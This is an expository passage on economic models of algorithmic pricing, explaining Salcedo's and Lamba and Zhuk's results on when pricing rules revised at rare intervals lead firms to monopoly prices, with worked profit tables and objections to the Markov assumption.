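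Firms in the model wait both for the next customer and for the rival's next price revision, and the two waits reduce the value of future profits by different amounts. Let r be the interest rate at which firms discount future profits. On average, a profit from the next customer is worth λ/(λ + r) of the same profit now, and this fraction plays the role of δ in the standard repeated game. A profit that starts only when the rival next revises is worth μ/(μ + r), which Lamba and Zhuk call the effective discount factor, β. If customers arrive at rate λ = 99r and revisions at rate μ = r/99, the first fraction is 0.99 and the second is 0.01. A firm then cares a great deal about profit from the next customer and hardly at all about profit that starts at the rival's next revision.

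### What the theorem guarantees

Salcedo proves that joint profits approach the monopoly level when customers arrive often and revisions are rare. Fix the interest rate r and a small number ε, and let t₀ be the first date by which both firms have had at least one revision opportunity. Suppose that λ/r is above a certain bound and that μ/r is positive but below a second bound, which depends on ε and λ. Then in every subgame perfect equilibrium, with probability above 1 − ε, the firms' expected joint profits from any date after t₀ onwards are within ε of the monopoly profit.

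How frequent customers must be depends on how close the result should come to the monopoly profit, and how rare revisions must be depends on both. For a given revision rate, the theorem may therefore guarantee only a rough approximation to the monopoly profit, or nothing.

The result covers all subgame perfect equilibria, not only Markov ones. When a firm revises, its choice may depend on every past price and algorithm. In the standard repeated game, this kind of dependence on history leads to the folk theorem.

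"Inevitable" applies only after t₀, however, and the rarer revisions are, the later t₀ comes. A firm at the start of the game values a constant stream of profit that begins at t₀ at

2μ/(2μ + r) × μ/(μ + r)

of the same stream beginning now. The first factor covers the wait until either firm revises, and the second covers the wait for the other. If μ is a tenth of r, the result is 1/66, or about 1.5%. Nearly all of the profit that matters to the firms at the outset therefore comes before the period that the theorem describes. Customers who buy after t₀ will probably pay high prices, but the theorem sets no minimum for prices before then. It also leaves open how the firms divide their joint profit.

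### The three steps of the proof

The first step of the proof is to find what a firm can achieve if its rival plays the best reply to its rule and neither firm ever revises. In the two-price game, three rules for firm A lead to very different results when firms are patient about the next customer.

| A's rule | B's best reply | A's profit per customer | B's profit per customer |
|---|---|---|---|
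| Always p_M | Always p_C | 0 | 3 |
| Always p_C | Always p_C | 1 | 1 |
| Grim trigger | Always p_M | 2 | 2 |

If A uses grim trigger, the firms' profits are on the Pareto frontier, where neither firm could earn more without the other earning less. If A always charges p_M, profits are also on the frontier, but A earns nothing. Salcedo shows that in the general model some rule and a best reply to it reach the frontier if λ/r is high enough. Customers have to arrive frequently because B must care more about the sales it would lose later than about the one it could win now.

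Next, the proof brings back revisions and shows that they hardly change B's reply if they are rare. Salcedo writes the value of the current pair of rules to a firm as the sum of two parts:

r/(r + 2μ) × average profit under the current rules + 2μ/(r + 2μ) × value after the next revision.

The 2 appears because either firm could be the next to revise. If μ is a hundredth of r, the current rules have a weight of about 98%.

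The two-price game shows roughly how rare revisions need to be for this step. Suppose A uses grim trigger and B has just read it. If B adopts grim trigger too, it earns 2 per customer until the next revision and at least about 1 after that, because A could exploit B's rule for only one sale before B also dropped to p_C. If B undercuts instead, it earns about 1 per customer until the next revision, since the single sale at 3 adds little when customers are frequent. After that it might earn as much as 3. B therefore prefers to follow A if 2r + 2μ is greater than r + 6μ, that is, if μ is below r/4, even though these assumptions are pessimistic about following and optimistic about undercutting.

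In the general model, Salcedo proves that a firm facing a suitable grim-trigger rule imitates it for at least

N = c₁ × r/μ − c₀

customers, where c₀ and c₁ are constants and c₁ depends on the prices in the rule. Halving the revision rate therefore roughly doubles the number of customers for whom the price is sure to stay high. The guarantee doesn't last forever because B's automaton also contains instructions for the distant future. By then A will probably have revised, so those instructions have little effect on B's profit and the proof cannot determine what they are.

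A firm can make this kind of offer each time it revises, so it won't accept much less than the offer would earn. Salcedo therefore concludes that at every revision after the first, the firms' expected profits are close to the frontier.

The last step shows that later revisions don't undo this. After t₀, the firms' expected joint profits at each revision are close to the monopoly profit, the most they could earn. The average can be that close to its maximum only if periods of low prices are rare. For example, if the maximum is 4 and the firms expect to average 3.99, the probability of averaging less than 3.9 is at most one in ten. This is why the theorem allows a small probability ε of a worse result, and why it rules out frequent or long price wars but not occasional ones.

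### Why a binding rule works as an offer

In the standard repeated game, firm A could charge p_M for a while, but B would not follow if it expected A to return to p_C. When rules are rarely revised, B can read in A's automaton that A will charge p_M if B does and p_C if B does not, and B knows that A probably can't change this for a long time. B can therefore calculate what each price would earn instead of guessing A's intentions, and it charges p_M because that earns more.

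The commitment also makes otherwise empty threats believable. In the standard game, a patient firm using tit-for-tat would rather forgive an undercut than retaliate. An automaton retaliates anyway, because its owner cannot intervene until the next revision. The general proof uses a grim-trigger rule that drops the price to zero after a departure. This punishment would be costly for the rule's owner, but B has to take it into account.

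Rare revisions also explain why the folk theorem's many other equilibria disappear. To sustain low prices, firms would have to punish a rival for choosing a cooperative rule. They can do that only by changing their own rules, and when β is close to 0, firms give almost no weight to what happens after the next revision. Lamba and Zhuk say the firms behave almost "myopically", each choosing the best reply to its rival's current rule. Firms that care so little about the future would charge p_C in the standard game, but here they accept the monopoly price because, under the rival's current rule, doing so earns them more before the next revision.

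Lamba and Zhuk confirm the result in a two-price model in which rules respond quickly to each other's prices. Each firm earns 2 if both charge p_M and 1 if both charge p_C, while a firm that undercuts earns 3 and leaves its rival with 0. A firm that faces tit-for-tat can choose which price both firms charge, but it cannot keep the 3 from undercutting, much as with a price-matching guarantee. For these profits, Lamba and Zhuk prove that every subgame perfect equilibrium leads to p_M if μ is below r/12. Their computations suggest that this is still true at β = 0.4, where μ is two thirds of r.

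These revision rates are very low. At an interest rate of 5% a year, even β = 0.1 means one revision in about 180 years. Salcedo also has a result for the opposite extreme, in which the revision rate goes to infinity. Firms then change their rules faster than customers arrive, so a rival can respond before anybody buys, as in the models of Stahl and Bhaskar. Lamba and Zhuk consider that case unrealistic too. Their model is meant for the range in between, where firms revise their rules several times a year and must consider how the rival will reply.

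## The two-price proof that the competitive price cannot last

At an interest rate of 5% a year, a firm whose rival revises its rule five times a year has a β of about 0.99, so nearly all the profit it cares about comes after the rival's next revision. Salcedo's proof doesn't cover such firms, because it applies only to firms that give this later period almost no weight. Lamba and Zhuk do cover them, but they add the assumption that the equilibrium is Markov perfect, which means that a firm's choice of rule may depend on its rival's current rule but not on the history that led to it.

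For two prices, they prove that no such equilibrium leaves both firms at p_C for any β between 0 and 1. For several common kinds of demand, both firms must end up at p_M. The full proof is in their 2022 working paper, and a revised version is forthcoming in *American Economic Review: Insights*.

### Four rules and where they lead

In this model, a rule sets a firm's price based only on the rival's current price. It can't depend on the rival's sales, which the firm doesn't see, or on past play, so firms can't use grim trigger. With two prices, there are only four possible rules.

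| Rule | Price if the rival charges p_M | Price if the rival charges p_C |
|---|---|---|
| Always high | p_M | p_M |
| Always low | p_C | p_C |
| Tit-for-tat | p_M | p_C |
| Reverse tit-for-tat | p_C | p_M |

The rules react to each other at short, regular intervals, so prices soon either stop changing or repeat in a cycle. The model ignores the firms' profits before then. Lamba and Zhuk show that if the intervals are short enough, counting these early profits adds no new kinds of equilibrium, except perhaps at a few special values of β.

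A firm with a revision opportunity can set its prices by hand for a few intervals before its new rule takes over. It can use these intervals to learn the rival's rule, by trying each price and watching the response, and to choose where prices start. If both firms use tit-for-tat, for example, they stay at whichever price they both start at, p_C or p_M. The firm that revised last prefers p_M, so it starts them there.

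The next table uses the profits of 2, 0, 3 and 1 from the first section. A has just revised its rule, and B still has its old one. Each cell gives A's and B's prices, with their profits per customer in brackets.

| A's new rule | B: always high | B: always low | B: tit-for-tat | B: reverse tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always high** | p_M, p_M (2, 2) | p_M, p_C (0, 3) | p_M, p_M (2, 2) | p_M, p_C (0, 3) |
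| **Always low** | p_C, p_M (3, 0) | p_C, p_C (1, 1) | p_C, p_C (1, 1) | p_C, p_M (3, 0) |
| **Tit-for-tat** | p_M, p_M (2, 2) | p_C, p_C (1, 1) | p_M, p_M (2, 2) | cycle (1.5, 1.5) |
| **Reverse tit-for-tat** | p_C, p_M (3, 0) | p_M, p_C (0, 3) | cycle (1.5, 1.5) | p_C, p_M (3, 0) |

When one firm plays tit-for-tat and the other plays reverse tit-for-tat, prices cycle endlessly through all four price pairs, and each firm earns an average profit of 1.5. The 2022 paper mostly excludes such cycles, on the grounds that constantly changing prices would confuse customers and encourage them to wait for a better price. The 2026 version allows the cycles and uses each firm's average profit, and the main result is the same.

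### Where β comes from

Suppose A has just revised, and the resulting prices earn it π per customer. It keeps earning π per customer until B revises. If A gets another opportunity before B does, it faces the same rule as last time and has no reason to change its answer. The firms therefore effectively take turns, even though their opportunities to revise arrive at random.

Customers arrive at an average rate λ, so A earns λπ per unit of time. The probability that B has not yet revised after a time t is e^(−μt), and profit at that time is worth e^(−rt) as much as profit now. Let V be the value to A of everything from B's revision onwards. The value to A of its whole future is then

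U = ∫ e^(−(r + μ)t) × (λπ + μV) dt = λπ/(r + μ) + μV/(r + μ),

where the integral runs from now to the end of time. A constant profit of 1 per customer is worth λ/r in total, so dividing U and V by λ/r expresses them as profits per customer. Calling the results u and v gives

u = (1 − β)π + βv, with β = μ/(μ + r).

The same equation holds for the firm that did not revise, with its own profit in place of π. The arrival rate λ drops out because it multiplies every profit equally. A phase is the time from one firm's revision to the other's next revision. The model then works like Maskin and Tirole's turn-taking game, with phases in place of rounds, rules in place of prices and β in place of δ.

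### The free offer

Now suppose both firms plan to choose the rule "always low" at every revision, whatever rule the other has. This is the closest counterpart to charging p_C forever in the standard repeated game. Each firm earns 1 in every phase.

1. A revises, and chooses tit-for-tat instead. B's rule still charges p_C, so A's rule copies p_C and A earns 1. The departure has cost A nothing.
2. B revises and finds that A is using tit-for-tat. If B keeps to the plan, it earns 1 in this phase and in every later one. But B could charge p_M for a moment, wait for A's rule to copy it, and then adopt tit-for-tat too. Both prices would stay at p_M, and B would earn 2 until A's next revision.
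3. According to the plan, A will then go back to always low. B's tit-for-tat rule would follow A's price down, so B would earn 1 from that point on. Accepting the high price is therefore worth (1 − β) × 2 + β × 1 = 2 − β to B, which is more than 1 for every β below 1.

B would not carry out the plan once A had chosen tit-for-tat, so the plan is not a Markov perfect equilibrium.

The standard proof fails at its second step, in which B charges p_C in every later round whatever A does. Here A's rule is still in force when B revises, and while it is, B earns 2 by charging p_M but only 1 by charging p_C.

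The third step changes too. In the standard game, A lost 1 by departing from p_C, but a firm playing tit-for-tat, as in Salcedo's two-day example, charges p_C until B departs from it.

Both changes are necessary. If firms take turns setting prices instead of rules, always charging p_C is still an equilibrium, because A can invite B to raise its price only by raising its own, and B then undercuts A. If A sets a tit-for-tat rule instead, B has no opportunity to undercut it.

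### Ruling out every other plan

So far this excludes only one pair of strategies. Firms might still plan to answer always low with always low but respond differently to tit-for-tat. To exclude all such plans, Lamba and Zhuk go through the sequences of rules that an equilibrium could produce. With the example's profits, the argument has four steps.

1. No firm chooses a rule that earns it 0 and its rival 3. Suppose A answered one of B's rules in this way. B could keep that rule, and A, whose choice depends only on B's rule, would give the same answer each time. B could then earn 3 for ever, which means that A would earn 0 for ever. But A can secure at least 1 by always choosing always low. The answer to always low must therefore be either always low or tit-for-tat.
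2. No firm answers tit-for-tat with always low. This would earn A 1 in the current phase when it could have had 2. A would accept that only if it were better off later with always low in place than with tit-for-tat. In that case A would also answer always low with always low, since the two rules earn the same there at first. By step 1, B answers always low with always low or tit-for-tat, so A would choose always low at every revision and earn 1 for ever. With tit-for-tat in place A can't do worse than that, so it has no reason to prefer always low.
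3. Once a firm has chosen tit-for-tat, the price goes to p_M at the next revision and stays there. The rival could answer with reverse tit-for-tat, but this brings it only 1.5 and leaves it with a rule that is easy to exploit, and Lamba and Zhuk prove that it is never the best answer. That leaves tit-for-tat and always high, both of which put the two firms at p_M. From then on each firm can secure 2 by choosing tit-for-tat, and the two can't earn more than 4 between them, so each earns exactly 2.
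4. The answer to always low is tit-for-tat. This earns 1 in the current phase and 2 in every later phase, which is worth (1 − β) + 2β = 1 + β. A firm that answers with always low earns 1 for at least two phases, so the most it can expect is 1 + β², which is smaller.

If each firm revises five times a year and both begin with always low, one gets a chance to revise after about five weeks on average and switches to tit-for-tat. The other gets its chance about ten weeks later and accepts, so both charge p_M less than four months after the start. The firm that switches first values its future at 1.99 per customer, slightly below the monopoly profit of 2, so the delay matters far less than in Salcedo's theorem.

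The proof needs the Markov assumption. In step 1, it ensures that A always responds to the same rule in the same way. It also prevents firms from punishing each other for playing tit-for-tat. Without the assumption, sufficiently patient firms can keep the price at p_C.

### Two ratios that decide the rest

Always low and tit-for-tat always lead to p_M once both firms have had a chance to revise, unless one of them starts with another rule. What happens after always high or reverse tit-for-tat depends on the profits, and Lamba and Zhuk describe these with two ratios. Writing π(p, q) for the profit of a firm that charges p while its rival charges q, they define

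x = [π(p_C, p_M) − π(p_M, p_M)] / [π(p_M, p_M) − π(p_C, p_C)]

y = [π(p_C, p_C) − π(p_M, p_C)] / [π(p_M, p_M) − π(p_C, p_C)].

The numerator of x is a firm's gain from undercutting a rival that charges p_M. The numerator of y is its loss from charging p_M when the rival charges p_C. The denominator of both is what a firm gains when both firms move from the competitive price to the monopoly price. In a prisoner's dilemma, x and y are both positive. For the firms' joint profit to be highest when both charge p_M, y must also be greater than x − 1.

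If a firm's rival is using always high, the firm can gain x in this phase by undercutting with always low. The rival then responds with tit-for-tat, so both firms charge p_C in the next phase, where each earns 1 less than at p_M on this scale. After that, both charge p_M. Undercutting is therefore more profitable if x is greater than β, and otherwise charging p_M straight away is more profitable.

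Theorem 1 in the 2022 paper states that a Markov perfect equilibrium always exists and lists the possible equilibria. The table shows how a firm responds to each rule.

| Rival's rule | Type I: x ≤ β | Type II: x > β | Type III: x > β and y < β(x − β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always low | Tit-for-tat | Tit-for-tat | Tit-for-tat |
| Tit-for-tat | Tit-for-tat or always high | Tit-for-tat | Tit-for-tat |
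| Always high | Tit-for-tat or always high | Always low | Reverse tit-for-tat |
| Reverse tit-for-tat | Always low | Always low | Reverse tit-for-tat |

If the model allows cycles and counts their average profit, one entry changes. In type I, a firm answers reverse tit-for-tat with tit-for-tat, without first undercutting, when y is less than 4β − 2 − 3x. This leads to p_M one phase sooner.

In types I and II, the firms end up at p_M from any starting point. In type III, they reach p_M if they start from the always low or tit-for-tat rule, but from the other two rules they take turns undercutting each other forever. Lamba and Zhuk call this the "alternating prices" equilibrium in the 2026 version. The firms do not settle at p_C in any of the three types.

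The theorem covers only strategies that give one definite response to each rule, so it does not apply to firms that randomise, as they do in Maskin and Tirole's price wars.

The example with profits of 2, 0, 3 and 1 has x = (3 − 2)/(2 − 1) = 1 and y = (1 − 0)/(2 − 1) = 1. Since β is below 1, x is greater than β, which rules out type I. Type III would require 1 < β(1 − β), but β(1 − β) is never more than 1/4. Only type II remains, so the monopoly price is the only lasting outcome at every β.

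Firms in this equilibrium may still undercut on the way. Suppose B starts with always high and A revises first.

| Phase | Revision | Prices of A and B | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A chooses always low | p_C, p_M | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | B chooses tit-for-tat | p_C, p_C | 1 | 1 |
| 3 onwards | A chooses tit-for-tat | p_M, p_M | 2 | 2 |

Firms in a type II equilibrium answer tit-for-tat with tit-for-tat rather than with always high. Both answers lead to p_M for now, but always high would give the rival a reason to undercut at its next revision, and the firm would then lose a phase's profit.

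### When firms alternate

The example can produce alternating prices if a firm that charges p_M against p_C earns 0.9 instead of 0. Then x is still 1, but y is 0.1. If β = 0.5, then β(x − β) = 0.25, which is more than y, so the type III equilibrium exists.

Suppose A has reverse tit-for-tat in place and B gets to revise. The table compares B's main options, with its profit in each phase.

| B's answer | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 | Phase 4 | Value to B |
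|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse tit-for-tat, if A will answer with the same | 3 | 0.9 | 3 | 0.9 | 2.30 |
| Always low | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.25 |
| Reverse tit-for-tat, if A will answer with always low | 3 | 0.9 | 1 | 2 | 2.10 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1.725 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.86 |

B's best response depends on what it expects A to do. If B expects A to answer reverse tit-for-tat with reverse tit-for-tat, B should choose reverse tit-for-tat too. The firms then alternate forever, each earning 3 after its own revisions and 0.9 after its rival's. If B expects A to answer with always low, B should also choose always low, and the price goes to p_M within a few phases. Both sets of expectations are consistent, so there are two equilibria for the same profits and β.

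Neither equilibrium leaves both firms at p_C. When they alternate, they earn a combined 3.9 per customer, compared with 4 if both charge the monopoly price and 2 if both charge the competitive price. The theorem rules out competitive profits in such a market, but customers who don't mind which firm they buy from can still always pay p_C, because one of the firms is always charging it.

Type III needs fairly unusual conditions. Lamba and Zhuk show that x must be below 2, that y must be below x²/4, and that β must lie between

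x/2 − √(x²/4 − y) and x/2 + √(x²/4 − y).

With x = 1 and y = 0.1, these limits are about 0.11 and 0.89. At an interest rate of 5%, a β of 0.89 corresponds to one revision about every two and a half years. If firms revised more often, the monopoly outcome would be the only one.

For any given profits, alternating prices disappear once revisions are frequent enough, because the condition for type III approaches y < x − 1 as β approaches 1, and y is always greater than x − 1. They also disappear when revisions are rare enough, because β(x − β) then falls towards 0.

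Lamba and Zhuk also plot the values of x and y that allow type III at some β, and point out that they fill only a small region. But the region's size is weak evidence of how often such values occur in real markets. Calculating x and y from particular kinds of demand is a better guide.

### Demand that leaves only the monopoly price

If y is greater than x, type III is impossible at every β, because β(x − β) is always less than x. The condition y > x means that charging p_M instead of p_C costs a firm more when its rival charges p_C than when its rival charges p_M. Most people would expect this of competing products, since a high price loses more customers when there is a cheap alternative. The alternating example had the opposite pattern, as the high price cost a firm 0.1 when its rival charged p_C and 1 when its rival charged p_M.

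Lamba and Zhuk prove that y is greater than x for two standard kinds of demand. In the linear version, production is free and a firm's profit per customer is

π(p, q) = p × [D − p + α(q − p)] / 2D,

where D is the price at which nobody buys even if both firms charge the same, and α measures how readily customers switch to the cheaper firm. If D = 12 and α = 1, the competitive price is 4 and the monopoly price is 6. Multiplying the profits by 6 to get whole numbers gives the following table.

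| | B charges 6 | B charges 4 |
|---|---|---|
| **A charges 6** | 9, 9 | 6, 10 |
| **A charges 4** | 10, 6 | 8, 8 |

Here x = (10 − 9)/(9 − 8) = 1 and y = (8 − 6)/(9 − 8) = 2. The value of y is larger because, when the rival raises its price from 4 to 6, a firm gains the same number of sales whether it charges 4 or 6, but each of those sales is worth more at 6. With this kind of demand, x is always 1 and y is always 1 + α, as long as α is small enough that the more expensive firm doesn't lose all its customers. The equilibrium is therefore of type II at every β.

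The other kind is discrete-choice demand, which economists often use in applied work. Each customer buys from A, buys from B or buys nothing, with probabilities that depend on the prices:

π(p, q) = p × e^(−bp) / (a + e^(−bp) + e^(−bq)).

A larger b makes customers more sensitive to price, and a larger a makes them more likely to buy nothing. Lamba and Zhuk give an example with a competitive price of 4 and a monopoly price of 8. Each firm earns 2.95 per customer if both charge 8 and 1.90 if both charge 4. If one charges 4 and the other charges 8, the cheaper firm earns 3.19 and its rival earns 0.95. This makes x about 0.23 and y about 0.90.

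With discrete-choice demand, the gap between y and x equals the difference between the two firms' chances of making a sale when one charges p_C and the other p_M. In the example, the cheaper firm sells to about 80% of customers and the more expensive one to about 12%, so y is 0.68 higher than x. The cheaper firm always sells more, so y is always greater than x.

Because x is so small here, the equilibrium is of type I whenever β is at least 0.23. A firm would not undercut a rival committed to always high, even though it could do so safely until the rival's next revision. By undercutting, it would gain 0.24 per customer in that phase and then lose 1.05 per customer in the next.

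The firms show this restraint partly because they have only two prices, so a firm that wants to undercut 8 has to drop to 4. If the firms in the example could also charge 5, 6 or 7, the best price against a rival at 8 would be 6, which earns 3.61. The immediate gain from undercutting would then be 0.66 per customer, almost three times the gain from dropping to 4.

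## Longer price lists and the limits of the uniqueness result

Adding prices between p_C and p_M gives firms more ways to undercut and many more rules to choose from. There are 27 rules with three prices, 256 with four and 3,125 with five, so Lamba and Zhuk can no longer compare every rule with every other. Their second theorem covers any list of equally spaced prices from p_C to p_M, but it doesn't establish a unique outcome.

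### What remains certain

Theorem 2 excludes rules that make prices cycle. In every Markov perfect equilibrium, it sets two lower limits on a firm's expected discounted average profit from a given revision onwards.

- After the first revision, neither firm ever expects less than the competitive profit, π(p_C, p_C).
- From some point on, at least one firm expects at least (1 − β) × π(p_M − Δ, p_M − Δ) + β × π(p_M, p_M), where Δ is the step between prices.

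The second limit lies between the monopoly profit and what each firm earns when both charge one step below the monopoly price. It is close to the monopoly profit if the steps are small or β is near 1. In the least favourable case, with three prices and β near 0, it is still what each firm earns when both charge the middle price.

The first limit holds because a firm can always choose the rule "always low". Its rival can't charge less than p_C, so the firm earns at least the competitive profit, π(p_C, p_C). This depends on p_C being the lowest price on the list. If the rival could charge less, "always low" might earn less than the competitive profit.

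The second limit comes from a more general version of the free offer. A firm can change one line of the rule it was about to choose, so that it charges p_M in response to p_M. This change doesn't lower its profit while its rival charges any other price. If both firms would otherwise earn less than the monopoly profit permanently, one could make this change and its rival would accept at the next revision. They therefore can't settle on prices that give both less than the monopoly profit. But a firm that already earns more than that has no reason to accept.

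### Seven against eight

Lamba and Zhuk construct an equilibrium in which this happens. They use the discrete-choice example from the previous section, with a competitive price of 4 and a monopoly price of 8, and let firms also charge 5, 6 or 7. The table gives a firm's profit per customer for each pair of prices.

| Own price | Rival at 8 | Rival at 7 | Rival at 6 | Rival at 5 | Rival at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
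| **8** | 2.95 | 2.41 | 1.86 | 1.36 | 0.95 |
| **7** | 3.39 | 2.87 | 2.29 | 1.74 | 1.25 |
| **6** | 3.61 | 3.16 | 2.64 | 2.08 | 1.55 |
| **5** | 3.54 | 3.21 | 2.79 | 2.30 | 1.80 |
| **4** | 3.19 | 2.97 | 2.68 | 2.32 | 1.90 |

Play can settle with A charging 7 and B charging 8. A then earns 3.39 and B earns 2.41, compared with 2.95 each if both charge 8 and 1.90 each if both charge 4. A's rule is to charge one step less than B, except that A responds to a price of 4 by charging 5. B's options against this rule are as follows.

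| B charges | A's rule charges | B earns in this phase | Prices of A and B after A's next revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7 | 2.41 | 7, 8 |
| 7 | 6 | 2.29 | 7, 8 |
| 6 | 5 | 2.08 | 7, 8 |
| 5 | 4 | 1.80 | 7, 8 |
| 4 | 5 | 2.32 | 7, 8 |

Whatever B does, it expects to return to charging 8 while A charges 7, so it chooses 8, which earns the most in the meantime.

In the last row, A answers 4 with 5, although answering with 4 would hurt B more in the short run. In this equilibrium, two firms that both charge 4 move to 8 together at the next revision, so B would accept 1.90 for one phase in return for 2.95 in every phase after that. Charging 5 keeps B from escaping this way.

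A does not want to change its price, because it earns more than the monopoly profit. If it cut its price to 6 while B charged 8, it would earn 3.61 for one phase. At B's next revision, prices would go to 5 for A and 4 for B, giving A only 1.80, before returning to 7 and 8. Lamba and Zhuk checked the equilibrium numerically at β = 0.9, 0.95 and 0.999, and for all β sufficiently close to 1. From some other starting points, the same strategies take both firms to 8.

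In a conference discussion of the working paper, *Discussion of "Pricing with Algorithms"*, the economist Florian Ederer (2022) asked why the theorem guarantees a high profit to only one firm. If one firm earns close to the monopoly profit, Ederer asked, shouldn't the other be charging the monopoly price too? In this example the other firm does charge the monopoly price, which is why it earns less.

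Customers gain little from the inequality. The two firms earn 5.80 together, compared with 5.90 at the monopoly price and 3.80 at the competitive one, and the average buyer pays about 7.4. If prices in this market settle permanently, the only pairs the theorem's two limits allow are 8 and 8, 7 and 8, or 6 and 7. With the longer price list, the theory therefore no longer predicts a unique pair, but it still rules out prices settling at the competitive level.

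### When firms can react to the past

Competitive prices return if firms are allowed to react to the whole history of rules, not just the rival's current one, which means replacing Markov perfect equilibrium with subgame perfect equilibrium. Lamba and Zhuk study the case with two prices and profits of 2, 0, 3 and 1.

When revisions are rare, p_M remains the only outcome, as it was in Salcedo's setting. Lamba and Zhuk prove this for β below 1/13, and their computations give the same outcome at β = 0.4. Even a firm with such a low β has a reason to offer tit-for-tat to a rival using always low. It earns 1 for now with either rule, but only tit-for-tat will let it earn 2 in the next phase.

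Ederer wrote that he had "absolutely no intuition" for this result, which reverses the effect of impatience in the standard repeated game. This happens because impatience weakens only the threats that could keep prices down. A tit-for-tat rule matches an undercut within the same phase, however low β is, but a rival can punish a firm for offering a high price only through a later choice of rule.

At β = 0.85, the computed set of equilibrium profits is large and includes the competitive outcome, in which each firm earns 1. To see what sustains the competitive outcome, suppose both firms are meant to choose always low forever, but A offers tit-for-tat instead.

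1. Accepting the offer is worth at least 2 − β to B, as in the two-price proof, which is 1.15 here. B will therefore refuse only if refusing is worth at least as much.
2. A must end up with no more than 1, or the offer would have been profitable. It can't end up with less, because it can secure 1 by always charging p_C.
3. The firms therefore need a continuation that gives A exactly 1 and B at least 1.15. Going back to always low gives B only 1, so B needs a reward for refusing, and A has to pay for it.

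Lamba and Zhuk's program found such a continuation. The firms choose "always low" 13 times in a row. For the next four phases, A charges p_M while B charges p_C, so B earns 3 each time and A earns nothing. The firms then spend one phase at p_C, A undercuts B in the next, and both charge p_M for the nine after that, before further changes.

The program starts with every conceivable pair of profits and discards those that no continuation can support, with a margin for rounding errors, so any mistake would leave too many pairs in the set. The computation is therefore good evidence that p_M is the only outcome at 0.4, and somewhat weaker evidence for any particular pair of profits at 0.85.

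### How often firms revise

If the interest rate is r, β corresponds to rβ/(1 − β) revisions per firm per year. At an interest rate of 5%, a β of 0.5 means that a firm revises its rule about once every 20 years. The next table converts the other values of β in the same way, still for profits of 2, 0, 3 and 1.

| β | Average time between a firm's revisions | Subgame perfect outcomes |
|---|---|---|
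| 1/13 | 240 years | Only p_M for any β below this |
| 0.4 | 30 years | Only p_M, by computation |
| 0.85 | 3.5 years | Many, including p_C, by computation |
| 0.99 | 10 weeks | Many |

Lamba and Zhuk regard values of β near 0.99 as realistic. A higher interest rate couldn't plausibly bring β down to 0.4, because with five revisions a year firms would have to discount the future at 750% a year. The result that the monopoly price is the only subgame perfect outcome therefore applies to a range of β that no firm with pricing software is likely to be in. In the realistic range, the claim that high prices are inevitable depends on the Markov assumption.

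### Is the Markov assumption reasonable?

In defence, Lamba and Zhuk argue that the continuations needed to keep prices competitive are too strange to believe. They built every continuation of up to 15 choices for the case above and found all of them irregular. Each would require the firms to hold very specific beliefs about each other. The example is stranger still because, at β = 0.85 and 5% interest, B would wait about 46 years for the first instalment of its reward.

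But the irregularity comes from a narrower requirement, that A's profits average exactly 1, and hardly any simple pattern of 0, 1, 2 and 3 does that except 1 forever. Lamba and Zhuk acknowledge that a random draw seen by both firms would remove much of the complexity, though they don't see what such a draw would mean for pricing algorithms. If prices only have to be competitive for a very long time, rather than forever, the average doesn't have to be exactly 1, and a regular plan is enough.

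Suppose each firm revises five times a year. Both plan to choose always low for 250 phases, or about 50 years, and then move to tit-for-tat. If A departs from this plan, for instance by offering tit-for-tat early, B answers with always low. A must then choose always high while B undercuts it for 65 phases, or 13 years, after which both charge p_M. If A breaks off the punishment, the punishment starts again, and a firm that fails to punish is punished in the same way. At the start, keeping to the plan is worth about 1.08 to A, and departing at most 1.05. Refusing A's offer is worth about 2.5 to B, while accepting it would bring 2 for ten weeks and then B's own punishment. Neither firm gains by departing, so the price stays at p_C for about 50 years.

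Nobody would expect two retailers to arrive at this plan without talking, but the plan is regular, so irregularity can't explain why it is implausible. A better objection is that any plan of this kind requires a firm to turn down a profitable offer because it expects its rival to be punished for making it. Sustaining p_C in the standard repeated game does not require this expectation, because ignoring a high price is the best reply.

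*Asynchronous Choice and Markov Equilibria* (Bhaskar and Vega-Redondo, 2002) gives an independent argument for Markov strategies in games where players take turns. It assumes that players have finite memories and pay a cost that depends on how much memory their strategies need. The 1998 version shows that every Nash equilibrium is Markovian under these assumptions. The rough idea is that a firm gains from remembering an old event only if its rival will act on that event later, when it is older still. With finite memories, this chain has to end, so neither firm gains from remembering the event. Firms also take turns in Lamba and Zhuk's model, where they choose rules. But storing a rival's old prices costs a firm almost nothing, so the argument has to rely on the cost of designing and running a complicated strategy.

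The Markov prediction seems a better guide here than the full set of subgame perfect equilibria. This is a judgement about which expectations firms are likely to hold, and it does not prove that high prices are inevitable.

### Can a firm read its rival's rule?

Salcedo's theorem and Lamba and Zhuk's both assume that a firm knows its rival's pricing rule when it revises its own. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues object in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020) that Salcedo's claim "hinges crucially" on each algorithm being able to decode the others while they stay unchanged, and they call the claim's practical relevance controversial.

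Lamba and Zhuk answer that the price tests a firm runs before choosing its rule cost almost nothing. With five prices and one price change an hour, trying them all takes five hours. The tests cost at most the share of the firm's discounted future that falls within those five hours, multiplied by the largest possible difference in profit. At 5% interest and with the profits in the five-price table, this is less than 0.0001 per customer. A firm that skipped the tests could lose far more by choosing the wrong reply.

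The answer is convincing when the price list is short and prices change often. If the list ran from 4.00 to 8.00 in one-cent steps, a firm would have 401 prices to try. Trying them all would take 17 days at one change an hour, but over a year at one a day, and a rival that revises its rule five times a year would probably have replaced it by then.

Rules with memory are harder for a rival to work out. Lamba and Zhuk accept that a firm might have to choose its own rule while still unsure of its rival's. To find out whether a rival uses grim trigger, for example, a firm has to undercut it, and if the rival does use grim trigger, the high price is gone for as long as the rival keeps that rule. Lamba and Zhuk conjecture that their main results would still hold for rules with few internal states, but they haven't proved it. Dorner adds that machine-learning algorithms are better described as black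 boxes than as transparent.

Even so, tit-for-tat is easy to recognize, and a firm that offers it wants its rival to understand it. In the two-price game, the rival only has to raise its price and see whether the other firm follows. The difficulty of decoding rules therefore weakens the proof that firms must reach high prices more than it weakens the idea that they can. The proof requires a best reply to every rule, including deliberately obscure ones.

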